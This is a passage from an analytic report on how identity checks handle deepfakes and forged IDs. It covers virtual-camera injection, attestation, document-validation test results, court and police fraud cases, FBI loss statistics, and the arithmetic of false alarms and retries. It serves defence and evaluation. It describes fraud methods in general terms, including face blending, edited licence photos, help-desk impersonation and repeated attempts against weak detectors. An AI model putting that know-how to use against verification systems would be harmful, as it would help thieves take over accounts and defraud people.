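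The researchers trained and tested the model on the attack sessions and 30,000 genuine ones. They report an area under the curve (AUC) above 0.9, which means that, given a random genuine session and a random attack, the model rates the genuine one as more likely to be genuine over 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

However, part of that success may come from differences in the devices used. Windows computers accounted for 42% of the attack sessions but only 7% of the genuine ones, which mostly came from Android phones. Ranking the sessions by operating system alone would give an AUC of about 0.75. The model is not given the operating system, but cameras behave differently on different systems, so it could have partly learned to tell the systems apart. A fairer test would compare attacks and genuine sessions on the same kind of device.

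A virtual camera is software, so its makers can change how it behaves. The detector also does not cover attackers who insert video at a later point without a virtual camera. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues therefore treat the detector as one layer of defense, alongside liveness checks and ordinary IT security.

Device attestation offers stronger evidence where it is available. The company's server sends the app a random number, and the phone returns a statement containing that number, signed with a cryptographic key that the app cannot copy. The statement confirms that the app is the company's own, unmodified version and is running on a genuine phone with an unaltered operating system. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old statement. Attestation therefore stops an attacker from sending video from a script that imitates the app.

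Attestation does not confirm what is in front of the lens, so an attacker with a genuine phone can point it at a screen playing a deepfake. But this replaces an injection attack with a presentation attack, which the better liveness checks are good at stopping. Attestation and liveness checks are therefore much more useful together than either is alone, unless the attacker can make an altered phone pass as a genuine one.

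The main obstacle is that attestation works best in an app on a fairly modern phone. The customer who lost her phone and opened the help page on a borrowed laptop is using a browser, which usually can't give a website the same assurance. The company could ask her to borrow a phone and install the app, which would be safer but would exclude some people. If it lets her continue in the browser, attackers can also use the browser to avoid the stronger check.

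Moving the customer to a video call with a member of staff leaves the same problem. DHS has warned that Zoom, Microsoft Teams and Webex let a participant substitute a virtual camera without telling the others, according to Biometric Update's *DHS fears digital injection attacks, seeks solution to secure live video streams*. DHS was looking for software that would alert people during a call, partly because it conducts immigration interviews by video.

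### Looking for signs of generation

A company can also run a deepfake detector, which examines the face for traces of generation. In principle, this works regardless of how the video reached the company. Kurmankhojayev and colleagues argue that better face-swapping tools are making image-based detection less effective, which is why they focused on the camera instead. They have a product to promote, but their argument is consistent with the record of speech detectors, which often did badly on recordings unlike their training data.

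Vendors' accuracy figures can hide this weakness. Howard and colleagues note that developers can train their systems on the public collections of spoofed faces that researchers use for testing, and so do better on them than they would on new material. They were discussing liveness checks, but the same problem applies to deepfake detectors. A useful test would use faces from generators the developer had no access to and send the videos through the same cameras and compression as real selfies. It would also set the threshold in advance, because choosing it afterwards hid serious failures in the speech contests.

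Even a perfect deepfake detector would accept an unaltered video of the account holder, because nothing in it is generated. Videos of real people were more common than generated ones in the injection attacks that Persona caught.

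## Can document checks tell a genuine ID from a forged or generated one?

The customer who lost her phone photographed her driving licence and her face, and the software compared the two. Instead of faking her face, an attacker could fake a licence with her name and the attacker's own portrait. A real selfie of the attacker will then match the portrait and should pass any liveness check. Unless the company already holds a photo of the customer, document validation is the only one of these checks that can stop the attack.

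### What survives in a photo

Software that checks a phone photo of a passport can't tilt the document, feel its raised print or shine ultraviolet light on it, as a border officer can. Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra (2026) note in *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, a survey of research on ID forgery, that special inks and raised features need physical inspection. A flatbed scan preserves microprinting (text too small to read without magnification), but the blur and compression of a phone photo can destroy it. A hologram changes with the viewing angle, but a still photo records only one angle.

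The way a card was made also leaves traces. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, explains that laser engraving, inkjet printing and iridescent ink each have a distinctive texture, and that poor light or low resolution can hide it. A company that accepts blurry photos so that customers don't have to retake them therefore makes forgery easier.

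Software can check an image of an ID for several signs of forgery. Genuine licences of the same type look almost identical apart from the personal details, so a wrong font or a misaligned field stands out. A photo of a screen often shows moiré, a ripple pattern that appears when the camera's pixel grid overlaps with the screen's, and a printed copy may show the printer's dots. An injected image, which bypasses the camera, may show neither. An edited area may have different noise or compression from its surroundings. Software can also compare details that appear twice, such as those printed on an American licence and repeated in the barcode on the back.

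### What a check digit proves

Passports and many national identity cards have a machine-readable zone, a few lines of characters that repeat the main details. Several entries are followed by a check digit, which helps software detect a misread character. For a date, the rule is to multiply the digits by 7, 3 and 1 in a repeating pattern, add the results and keep the last digit of the total.

A birth date of 14 March 1990 appears as 900314, which gives

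9×7 + 0×3 + 0×1 + 3×7 + 1×3 + 4×1 = 91,

so the check digit is 1. If the software misreads the 3 as an 8, the total becomes 126. The check digit should then be 6, and the mismatch reveals the mistake. The rule catches every error in a single digit of a date.

If a forger changes the year to 1985, the date becomes 850314, the total is 99, and the forger prints a 9 after the date. The false date then passes the check. Because the rule is public and uses no secret, a correct check digit is almost no evidence that the document is genuine, though a wrong one can expose a careless forger or a bad photo. A barcode that matches the front of a licence has the same weakness, because a forger can print both. Only something a forger cannot produce, such as the issuer's digital signature in a passport chip, would show where the data came from.

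### Seven products against forged licences

The second track of RIVR, the DHS programme that also tested selfie checks, compared seven commercial document validation products. The forgeries used in the test came through a collaboration with the forensic laboratory of Homeland Security Investigations, a federal agency. *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* gives the main results, and its publisher, Biometric Update, also published exact figures for two vendors, Microblink and Incode.

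| Product | Forgeries accepted | Genuine documents rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Microblink | 0.88% | 3.15% |
| Unnamed system 3 | just under 5.7% | over the limit |
| Incode | 13.79% | 0.6% |
| Unnamed system 4 | over 10% | over 97% |

The limits were 10% for accepting forgeries and 10% for rejecting genuine documents, according to Microblink's *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification*, and NIST sets the same limits for document validation. Five of the seven products accepted too many forgeries, and four rejected too many genuine documents. Only Microblink's product stayed within both limits, and it was also the only one to meet DHS's stricter goal for false acceptance.

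System 4 accepted fewer than 3% of the genuine documents and more than 10% of the forgeries, so a forged licence was over three times as likely to be accepted as a real one. The vendor may have configured it badly, but a company that bought it based on a brochure would have had no warning. An older edition of NIST's guidance made such differences easy to overlook, because it counted a product as an appropriate technology if it could perform just one of the listed authenticity tests.

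Biometric Update says the genuine documents came from Maryland and California, while Microblink says there were more than 2,000 from 23 states and Washington, DC, alongside thousands of forgeries. Microblink took part in the test and gives more detail, but as the winner it benefits if the test sounds thorough. It is also impossible to tell whether the industry is improving. According to Biometric Update's *DHS S&T invites applications for ID document authenticity track of RIVR*, twelve products took part in the previous round, but DHS had not released its full results when it opened applications for this one.

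There is no good evidence that any of the forgeries were AI-generated. Incode says the track included "synthetic and tampered documents" and that its product caught fraudulent documents at the rates the programme's goals required. Since that product failed to meet even the 10% limit, Incode's account is not reliable evidence of what the test contained. DHS's later decision to add AI-generated documents to RIVR also suggests that it had not targeted them before. The track is best treated as a test against conventional forgeries, and most of the products failed it.

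### Contests on ID cards

Academic contests show more about how a detector's errors depend on its threshold. *Second Competition on Presentation Attack Detection on ID Card* (Tapia, Nieto and colleagues, 2025) used 23,851 images of cards from Chile, Guatemala, Mexico and Panama. The attacks were printed copies, photos of screens, and composites, such as a card with another person's face pasted on. Incode won the open track, where teams could train on their own private data, with an equal error rate of 6.36%. The previous year's best entry had a rate of 21.87% on the same images.

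Incode's false rejection rate rose steeply as the threshold became stricter:

| Forgeries accepted | Genuine cards rejected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6% |
| 5% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 23.0% |

The first row suggests that a slightly stricter threshold might have brought Incode's product within both limits in RIVR, where it rejected hardly any genuine documents. RIVR used different documents, however, and the last row shows that a very strict setting would reject many genuine ones.

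The next-best team in the open track had an equal error rate of 23.9%, and the gap is probably due to access to genuine documents. The organisers trained one of their own three detectors on a large private collection, and its rate was 6.07%, slightly better than Incode's. Another used the same private images of genuine cards but took its forgeries from public collections, and its rate was only a little higher, at 7.10%. Forgeries are fairly easy to make for training, but privacy law keeps most researchers from collecting other people's identity cards. All but one of the public collections that Das and colleagues examined contain mock-ups or wholly synthetic cards. The exception consists of small patches cut from the real Spanish cards of only 30 people.

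The 2026 contest added passports. Tapia, Nieto and colleagues (2026), in *The Third Competition on Document Forgery Detection on ID-Cards and Passports*, rank the teams, as in 2025, by a weighted average of three false rejection rates,

score = 0.2 × FRR₁₀ + 0.3 × FRR₅ + 0.5 × FRR₁,

where FRR₁₀ is the share of genuine documents the system rejects when its threshold lets through 10% of attacks, and likewise for 5% and 1%. Lower is better. Incode won both tracks, with 27.8% when every team trained on the same synthetic images and 68.7% in the open track. A score of 68.7% means that the best entry, set strictly, would have turned away most genuine documents.

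Facephi's *Joint Research Against Document Fraud in Identity Documents*, written by one of the competition's organisers, says that error rates have fallen every year in both tracks. But the winning score in the open track worsened sharply to 14.8% in 2025. Detectors may not have deteriorated, because the two years used different documents and attacks, but the scores don't support a claim of steady progress. Facephi's conclusion that no system yet has a low error rate on documents from every country is more convincing.

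Incode points out that it did not control the capture conditions, the mix of documents or the attack methods in the contest, and says that it controls all three in production. A vendor can insist on a sharper photo and know which documents its customers use, but it does not choose the attacker's methods.

### Editing a photo of a real document

The 2025 ID-card contest left out attacks that exist only as digital files, such as an edited photo of a genuine licence. The attacker changes only the name, a date or the portrait. The rest of the picture is real, including the background pattern and any of the hologram the camera captured, so the detector has to find a small false area.

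*DeepID Challenge of Detecting Synthetic Manipulations in ID Documents* (Korshunov, Vidit and colleagues, 2025) describes the first public contest on this problem. The organizers gave the 26 teams pictures of invented cards, some altered by swapping the face or rewriting text with generative software. They then tested the entries on more of these cards and on a private set of 20,000 images based on real identity documents.

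The contest used the F1 score, 2PR/(P+R), where the precision P is the share of flagged images that were forged and the recall R is the share of forged images that the detector flagged. A perfect detector scores 1. In a test with equal numbers of forged and genuine images, a program that flagged every image would score 0.67.

The winning team, Sunlight, scored 0.991 on the invented cards and 0.719 on the real documents. The team with the best score on the real documents, 0.788, had done worse than the free baseline on the invented cards. A company that chose a detector by its results on the invented cards would have missed the one that did best on real documents.

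The Sunlight team also noticed that the genuine training images had a JPEG quality of 95 and the altered ones 75. A detector could therefore have told many of them apart by compression alone. Sunlight varied the compression during training, which should have reduced that risk, but other entries may have relied on the difference.

Small changes to text were the hardest to find. According to Das and colleagues, none of the entries could reliably locate a change to a single field, such as a surname or birth date, when the organisers had trained the editing software on similar documents and smoothed the edges. Logical checks added very little, and they cannot detect a change that keeps the dates plausible, such as making somebody five years older. One team tested whether the dates were in a possible order and implied a plausible age, and also looked for inconsistent fonts and edges. Its overall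 score was 0.709, against 0.706 for the baseline it started from.

### OnlyFake

Fully generated IDs became a public concern in February 2024, when 404 Media reported on OnlyFake, an underground site that claimed to use "neural networks" to produce pictures of fake IDs. Das and colleagues report that the pictures sold for roughly $15 each, and that the operator was later arrested and pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 documents. According to media reports and online posts, customers had used such pictures to pass checks at financial companies, including Revolut, Coinbase and PayPal.

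Das and colleagues call the documents AI-generated, but Vinogradov doubts that they were made mainly with AI. After examining public samples, he thinks the site more likely filled in ready-made templates with ordinary image editing and perhaps used AI for portraits, signatures or blending. Files from a similar service, VerifTools, contained traces of standard editing software. A guilty plea to selling fake documents does not show how the seller made them.

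How the pictures were made hardly matters for the companies that accepted them. A cheap picture of an ID that did not exist was apparently enough to pass their checks, and if Vinogradov is right, those checks would have been weak even without generative AI.

### What image models can produce

Vinogradov also prompted a range of public image models to create identity documents from scratch. The results were poor, with garbled text, cartoonish styling and, on several Californian licences, pictures of bears. The models did better when editing an existing card, but they smoothed away security patterns, distorted tiny text and sometimes damaged areas outside the requested edit. He concludes that such models pose a limited threat to checks that examine a document's materials and texture.

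That conclusion depends on a trained person examining a clear image. Vinogradov did not test his images on any commercial product, and he accepts that a bad photo would hide many of the flaws. His tests also date from January 2026 or earlier, and image models have improved quickly. In a later experiment by Das and colleagues, models correctly reproduced the script in 98% of English text fields, but in only 12% of Chinese and 6% of Bengali ones. A check for malformed characters could therefore catch almost no fake British licences but work well on Bangladeshi identity cards, at least until models can reproduce Bengali accurately.

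Das and colleagues then tested whether detectors could recognise cards made with generative tools. They rebuilt the layouts of real document types, replaced the text and faces with generative editing, and printed 140 cards on plastic. They photographed each card with four devices and compared the pictures with 136 images of genuine documents. These are the results for four of the nine models, at their default threshold:

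| Model | Fakes accepted | Genuine documents rejected | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.1% | 5.9% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| DINOv2, with training on ID images | 27.1% | 38.2% | 29.4% |
| Sunlight's contest entry | 25.0% | 61.8% | 50.7% |

All nine would have rejected more than 70% of the genuine documents if set to accept only 1% of the fakes. Sunlight's detector did no better than guessing, but the comparison is unfair because its developers trained it to find edits in digital files, and these were photos of printed cards. The general-purpose models did better than the detectors despite having no special training. They were already old when the researchers tested them in June 2026, so current ones may do better still. Even so, a company should not let its AI support agent judge a licence by looking at it, because GPT-5 would have accepted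 more than a third of these fakes.

Refusals by generative models do not seem to reliably stop people from making fake IDs. Vinogradov obtained images of identity documents from both commercial and free models, and Das and colleagues cite a 2025 public demonstration in Bengaluru of a generative model producing realistic copies of Indian identity cards. A provider can tighten its rules, but it has no control over models that people have already downloaded. Some models add a watermark or hidden metadata to their output, but converting the file can remove these marks, and many verification systems ignore them.

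### Checking more than the picture

Vendors and regulators reply that a company can rely on more than a single picture. According to Vinogradov's summary, Singapore's financial regulator recommends asking for a short video of the customer tilting the document, examining the file for signs of manipulation, and comparing the details with trusted sources, such as the issuer's records. The video is harder to fake than a still image because the hologram has to change correctly as the card moves.

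A company can also compare the documents it receives with one another. Sites that make fake IDs from templates reuse the same layouts and backgrounds, so their fakes resemble each other. Das and colleagues describe a system that grouped 20,448 images of Canadian IDs by visual similarity and found 276 forgeries, including 222 that existing detectors had missed. The result is impressive against people who forge in bulk, but the method would help less against an attacker who makes one licence to take over one account.

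Looking up the details in the issuer's database is the strongest of these checks when someone opens an account under an invented name, because no record will match. It is much weaker in account recovery, where the attacker impersonates a real customer. If the attacker has copied her name, birth date and licence number correctly, the details will match her record. The lookup then exposes the forgery only if the issuer also compares the portrait, and many issuers do not offer private companies that service.

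A company that kept a copy of the customer's licence from sign-up can expose a substituted portrait by comparing that copy with the new image, without help from the issuer. But if the customer has renewed her licence since then, it may have a new photo and even a new number, so a difference between the two images doesn't prove fraud.

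## What do documented fraud cases show?

Like laboratory tests, fraud cases show which fakes a check can stop, but they also show which fakes thieves choose to make and how often they succeed without any. A better deepfake detector would have helped in only some of the best-documented cases. In some, software accepted a generated face. In others, a fake persuaded an employee, or attackers got in because nobody verified their identity, as in the Instagram thefts.

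### Dozens of accounts at ABN AMRO

In June 2026, the Amsterdam District Court sentenced a 34-year-old man to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended, for opening accounts at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO in other people's names. The bank asked new customers for a selfie and a picture of an identity document. At a hearing in March, prosecutors said he had fooled the face comparison with doctored images of his own face, according to DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026). Some of the identity documents came from social media, and others from people who had enquired about a flat advertised online and sent a copy of their ID when asked.

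In March, the court heard of 46 bank accounts, but Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026), a summary of the broadcaster NOS's report on the verdict, gives the number as 47.

The most detailed account in English is *Deepfake Bank Fraud*, an article by Brightside, a company that sells training against phone scams. It explains that the man blended his own features with the portrait on each document. The selfie only had to look enough like the document's owner to reach the software's threshold.

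Brightside calls the documents genuine, but the people who answered the advertisement had sent only copies, and the charges included forging documents. When officers stopped the man at a border crossing, he was carrying dozens of fake IDs and envelopes of debit cards and PINs. The bank's document validation may therefore have failed, in addition to its face comparison.

The scheme was discovered when one application combined a woman's ID with a selfie of a man. According to Brightside, the software had accepted the pair, but a human reviewer noticed the mismatch. The bank then investigated and found the other accounts. In court the man denied knowing about any deepfakes. He said he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos, and that someone else had produced the images by controlling his computer remotely. But he had several of the pictures and documents on his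 phone and had transferred money to some of the accounts.

The court ordered the man to pay the bank just over €13,000 in compensation, though prosecutors had asked for €6,240, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026). That is less than €300 for each of the 47 accounts. Other people probably lost much more, because criminals used the accounts for bank-helpdesk fraud, as Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026) reports. In this fraud, callers pose as bank staff and talk customers into handing over money or access. Criminals can then move the stolen money into an account in a stranger's name.

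Gangs that commit bank helpdesk fraud steal mainly by talking to people. Crimesite's *Tot anderhalf jaar celstraf voor bankhelpdeskfraude* (2026) describes two men, convicted in Arnhem in November, whose victims got calls about supposed problems with their bank accounts. *Rotterdam police arrest AI scammers over €400k thefts* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes a fake helpdesk that took nearly €400,000 from 170 people by persuading them to install an app that could read the chip in their bank card. These thefts depended on customers installing the app, whatever AI the gang used.

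It is harder to say what would have stopped the man in Amsterdam. Brightside blames a weak test of whether a live person was present, but it gives no evidence about which checks ABN AMRO ran and accepts that news reports do not establish how the man delivered the selfies. iProov (2026), which sells liveness checks, says he did everything through the bank's mobile process. A good liveness check would have helped if he had held the pictures up to a camera, and a check on the video's source would have helped if he had injected them.

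The bank could also have compared new selfies with those of other recent applicants. Each blended picture contained part of the same man's face, so some might have matched each other, although blending would have weakened the resemblance.

### Lost identity cards in Hong Kong

In 2023, Hong Kong police arrested six people over the use of eight identity cards in 90 loan applications and 54 attempts to register bank accounts. Police said generated faces had deceived facial recognition at least 20 times. The cards' owners had already reported all eight lost, so a bank able to check card numbers against a list of lost cards could have rejected the applications without examining a face.

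According to Brightside, the second group used 21 stolen cards to make 44 account applications, about 30 of which succeeded. As in Amsterdam, its members merged a fraudster's face with the cardholder's portrait. They used the accounts to launder money and commit credit fraud. Police arrested eight people in April 2025. Brightside does not say how much money was lost or how police found the group.

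The case shows that the method worked repeatedly, for more than one person and outside the Netherlands. The group succeeded in 30 of 44 attempts (68%), but that is not a reliable estimate of the false acceptance rate of face checks in Hong Kong. Police could count only the applications they had connected to this group, and a group that failed every time would have attracted less attention.

### The Arup video call

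The best-known deepfake fraud took place over a video call and did not involve a biometric check. In February 2024, Hong Kong police announced that an employee of a multinational company had paid HK$200 million, about $25 million, after seeing what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues on the call. In May, the British engineering firm Arup confirmed that it was the victim.

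The employee had first received a message about a secret transaction and suspected phishing. Seeing and hearing familiar colleagues on the call removed that suspicion, and the employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts. The employee discovered the fraud after later checking with head office.

Police believed that the fraudsters had prepared the video in advance from public footage of the real executives, although people often describe the case as a live deepfake. The figures on the screen asked the employee for a self-introduction, gave instructions and ended the call abruptly, without a real conversation. If the police were right, an unexpected question might have exposed the fake. Asking one would be a poor defence today, because systems such as AVTR-1 can generate a talking and listening face in real time.

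Checking with head office before paying would have prevented the loss. Requiring a second person to approve large payments would also have helped, provided that person confirmed the order outside the call. The case is good evidence that a deepfake can persuade an employee who is already suspicious. It involved no selfie or voiceprint checks, so it provides no evidence about how often they fail.

### Callers who ask the help desk for a password

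Employees also lose passwords and phones, and they call an IT help desk to get back into their accounts. An attacker who poses as an employee on such a call is attempting account recovery through a human instead of the AI support agent.

Clorox, an American maker of cleaning products, says an attacker entered its network on 11 August 2023 by calling its help desk, which Cognizant ran. Clorox sued Cognizant in July 2025. It alleges that the caller claimed to have no password, and that the agent supplied one without verifying who was calling and also reset the employee's multi-factor authentication. The caller then allegedly did the same with the account of a second employee, who worked in IT security.

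Clorox disclosed unauthorised activity on its systems three days later, but the disruption to its business lasted much longer. It puts the damage at about $380 million, around fifteen times Arup's loss, and wants to recover that amount. Cognizant replies that Clorox hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, not for cybersecurity. But Clorox bases its account of the calls on recordings, which are better evidence than most victims of phone fraud have.

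The complaint does not describe a cloned voice, and one would have helped the attacker little. An agent who has never spoken to an employee can't notice that the voice is wrong, and this help desk did not compare the caller's voice with a voiceprint. Calling the employee back on a number from the staff directory would probably have stopped the attack, as would software that blocked all resets until the caller had passed a separate check.

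Two-factor authentication, which protected Instagram accounts, gave no protection here, because the help desk that supplied the password could also reset the second factor.

The British retailer Marks & Spencer has given a similar account of an attack in April 2025. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that the attackers got in by impersonating someone whose details they had, and that a third party was involved. The company expected the attack to reduce its profit that year by about £300 million before insurance and other savings. Norman didn't give enough detail to establish which identity check, if any, the attackers faced.

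### What the FBI's $893 million includes

These cases show that generated faces have deceived banks, but they don't show how common such fraud is. U.S. Bank's *AI Fraud* reports that the FBI received more than 22,000 complaints in 2025 about scams "involving AI-generated voice or video", which cost victims about $893 million.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 22,364 complaints and $893,346,472 in losses as "AI Related", which it defines as cases where the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". This category is broader than AI impersonation. It would include a complaint about a cloned voice, but also one about a scam email that the victim thought a chatbot had written, and apparently one about a worthless investment in an AI company.

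About 71% of the money comes from investment fraud. The FBI explains that these criminals often use AI to hold thousands of different conversations with potential victims, though some also use fake videos of celebrities. The crimes closest to identity verification make up a much smaller part of the total:

| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses from that crime |
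|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical or customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Identity theft | 460 | $1.6 million | 0.9% |
| SIM swap | 14 | $13,082 | 0.1% |

Business email compromise means tricking a business into sending money, often by posing as an executive or a supplier. Arup's loss would fit this category, and it was nearly as large as the combined losses from all AI-related business email compromise reported to the FBI in 2025. A single large case can therefore change an annual total substantially even if the crime has not become more common.

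The breakdown is also incomplete. The FBI assigns each complaint only one crime type and applies the AI label only after that, so the complaints in its full breakdown should add up to 22,364. They total only 13,496, with losses of about $799 million. The missing $95 million in losses could considerably increase the figure for any of the smaller crime types.

The figures for AI-related fraud depend on what victims noticed. The FBI notes that investment fraud as a whole cost over $8 billion, and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. Some surely don't, but the gap between that total and the AI-related one cannot show this, because it also includes any frauds that used no AI. Victims can also mistake a real voice for a cloned one. In Müller and Choong's listening game, players judged more than a third of the genuine clips to be fake, so a victim's belief that a voice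 was cloned is fairly weak evidence that it was.

Despite these problems, the report gives some sense of proportion. AI-related complaints made up 2.2% of all complaints in 2025 and 4.3% of the losses. Account takeovers led to about 4,700 complaints and $359.7 million in losses, or roughly $76,500 per complaint. The FBI has warned that criminals pose as bank support staff to take over accounts. The AI label was new in 2025, so the report cannot show whether AI-related fraud is growing.

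### What a rise in detected deepfakes means

Companies that sell identity checks publish growth rates for the fraud they detect. In November 2026, for example, Entrust reported a 165% rise in the deepfakes it had detected. Such figures cover only the vendor's own clients. Detections can rise because attackers send more deepfakes, but also because the detector improves, the vendor gains clients, or its new clients attract more fraud than its existing ones.

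Suppose a vendor's clients faced 1,000 deepfakes last year and the detector caught 40% of them. The table compares that year with two possible versions of the next:

| Year | Deepfakes sent | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |
| Next year, with a better detector | 1,325 | 1,060 | 265 |
| Next year, with better deepfakes | 3,000 | 390 | 2,610 |

These numbers are invented. In the second row, detections rise by 165% while the number of deepfakes that get through falls by more than half. In the third, attackers send three times as many deepfakes and get through more than four times as often, but detections fall slightly. A buyer who saw only the "caught" column would wrongly conclude that the second year was the most dangerous.

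Percentages of detected fraud have the same weakness. Brightside notes that vendors attribute roughly one in five biometric fraud attempts to deepfakes, close to Persona's figure of nearly one in four fraudulent selfies. Brightside warns that the companies behind such figures sell deepfake detection and use methods that are hard to compare. It takes the figures as a sign that the problem is real and growing, but considers a court case better evidence than any vendor's percentage. That seems right, though Brightside sells training and has a commercial reason to say that people are the main weakness.

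Brightside cites an MIT Technology Review investigation that found roughly two dozen Telegram channels selling stolen biometric data and software for defeating banks' identity checks. The sellers named well-known banks and exchanges as targets. This suggests there is demand, but the sellers have reason to exaggerate what their software can do, and an advertisement does not show that anybody used it successfully.

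### The frauds missing from the figures

The US Treasury's financial crime bureau, FinCEN, has better evidence because banks must report suspicious activity to it. In a November 2024 alert, FinCEN said these reports had mentioned suspected deepfakes more often since 2023, especially altered or generated identity documents. The alert listed warning signs, such as a customer using third-party webcam software during a live check or a photo that does not fit the stated date of birth. It did not include the number of reports.

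FinCEN also noted that banks often discovered the fakes when they rechecked the documents customers had submitted to open accounts, after the fakes had passed the original check. The alert asked banks to include a key phrase in future reports about deepfakes, which makes those reports easier to count. A published count would be more useful than the FBI's total, because bank staff can examine the pictures and the account's history. It would still miss fakes that banks hadn't noticed and include some false alarms.

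All these figures leave out successful frauds, for several reasons. People may not know that a thief has used their ID to open an account. A bank that loses money on a loan may record the loss as a bad debt or an ordinary identity theft without checking the applicant's selfie again. Companies also have little reason to publicise a failure. Arup, for example, confirmed that it was the victim of a fraud about three months after the first police statement on the case.

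Discovery can also depend on a fraudster's careless mistake. ABN AMRO uncovered dozens of accounts because one application showed a man's face beside a woman's ID. If the man had used only men's documents, the bank might have taken much longer to find the accounts, and until then none would have counted as deepfake fraud.

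## How much protection do these error rates give in a support queue?

Detector tests usually contain many fakes, whereas nearly everyone who contacts a support line is a genuine customer. Attackers can also try again after a failure, and many companies combine several checks. These conditions all affect how much protection a given error rate provides. The three illustrative calculations here take most of their error rates from published tests, but use invented traffic and attacker behaviour.

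### When fraud is rare

Suppose a company receives a million calls, 1,000 of them with synthetic speech, and runs an anti-spoofing detector on every call. The detector misses 3.3% of the fakes and wrongly flags 3.3% of the genuine callers, which is about the best result in the tests that four teams ran after the ASVspoof 5 contest. It catches 967 fakes but also flags 32,967 genuine callers, so only 2.8% of its flags are correct.

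The general formula, as *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives it, is

share of flags that are right = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F),

where π is the share of calls that are synthetic, T is the share of synthetic calls that the detector catches, and F is the share of genuine calls that it flags. In the example, the detector is about 29 times as likely to flag a fake as a genuine call, but there are 999 genuine calls for every fake.

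Detectors usually do worse on unfamiliar recordings. The second row of the table assumes an error rate of 13.4%, which is within the range of the same four detectors' error rates on other collections. The last two rows use results that Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026) report for their company's commercial detector in *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*.

| Assumed performance | Fakes caught | Genuine callers flagged | Flags that are right |
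|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% error on both sides | 967 | 32,967 | 2.8% |
| 13.4% error on both sides | 866 | 133,866 | 0.6% |
| ARCAS 290M, as on ASVspoof 5 | 999 | 1,598 | 38% |
| ARCAS 290M, as on social media clips | 788 | 42,557 | 1.8% |

The social media clips are the ML-ITW collection, on which eleven older detectors did little better than guessing. ARCAS 290M did much better, with an equal error rate of 11%, but still missed about a fifth of the fakes. Selvarajan and colleagues expect call centres to resemble the easier collections. They have some evidence, since the detector's accuracy on ASVspoof 5 stayed at or above 99.69% in all the phone and internet conditions tested. But the speakers in that collection were reading audiobooks, while customers call from places like cars and kitchens. A real support line therefore probably falls between the last two rows.

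Nobody knows the true share of synthetic calls either, and the result depends heavily on it. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, consider a defence that stops 90% of attacks and leaves 99% of legitimate interactions alone. If 1% of interactions are attacks, 47.6% of its interventions are against real attacks. With the same error rates, that figure falls to 8.3% if 0.1% of interactions are attacks, and to 0.9% if 0.01% are.

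This is an old problem in computer security. Axelsson (1999) argued that false alarms were the main limit on intrusion detection software, and that a useful system might need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000. The support line in the example could tolerate a higher rate. If the detector wrongly flagged 1 genuine caller in 1,000, about half of its flags would be correct.

A flag is useful even at 2.8%, because the flagged calls make up 3.4% of the traffic and contain 97% of the fakes. A company would be wrong to turn all those callers away, but it has good reason to check them more carefully than everyone else.

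### When attackers can try again

If a document check accepts 5.7% of forgeries and attempts are independent, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.943¹⁰, or 56%, so at least one succeeds 44% of the time. In general, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

The table applies this to three products from the DHS document test, using rates from Biometric Update and Microblink.

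| One attempt | Three attempts | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88% | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| 5.7% | 16% | 44% |
| 13.8% | 36% | 77% |

Real attempts are not independent. If an attacker photographs the same forged licence ten times, a wrong font will appear in all ten pictures. Software may also give the same answer to the same input. Selvarajan and colleagues resubmitted 20 fixed recordings every half hour throughout their test, and the detector's output never changed. In the extreme case, 5.7% of forgeries would always pass and the rest would always fail, so ten attempts with one forgery would be no better than one.

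However, attackers can change how they make forgeries and look for the kinds a detector misses more often. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports that one speech detector's equal error rate ranged from 0.48% to 7.74% depending on how the fakes were made. When the detector ARCAS 290M was tested on ASVspoof 5, a single generator accounted for about 6% of the fakes but nearly half of those the detector missed. An attacker who finds a method that works can reuse it on other accounts, with a higher chance of success than the average error rate implies.

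A limit on retries helps most against a thief who wants one particular account, such as one with a valuable username. If attempts are independent, allowing three instead of ten cuts the thief's chance of getting past system 3 from 44% to 16%. The count has to carry over between conversations and between chat and phone, or the thief can start again.

The per-account limit does little against a thief who will take any account. One attempt on each of 1,000 accounts would get into about 57 of them, and no account would reach its limit. So a company also needs to count attempts that share a device, a face or a document template.

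Strict limits on attempts also hurt customers. Someone with a worn licence may fail three times for the same reason, and an attacker can lock out the account's owner by using up the attempts. Making people wait after several failures is usually better than blocking them permanently.

Buyers should also check whether a published rate already includes retries. The FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2025) defines false acceptance per transaction, not per attempt. If a product allows three photos in one transaction, its rate under that definition covers all three.

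### When two checks fail together

Kinnunen, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *t-EER*, analyse a voice login system that accepts a caller only if both the voiceprint verifier and the anti-spoofing detector do. If the two make their errors independently,

fakes accepted = (verifier's rate) × (detector's rate).

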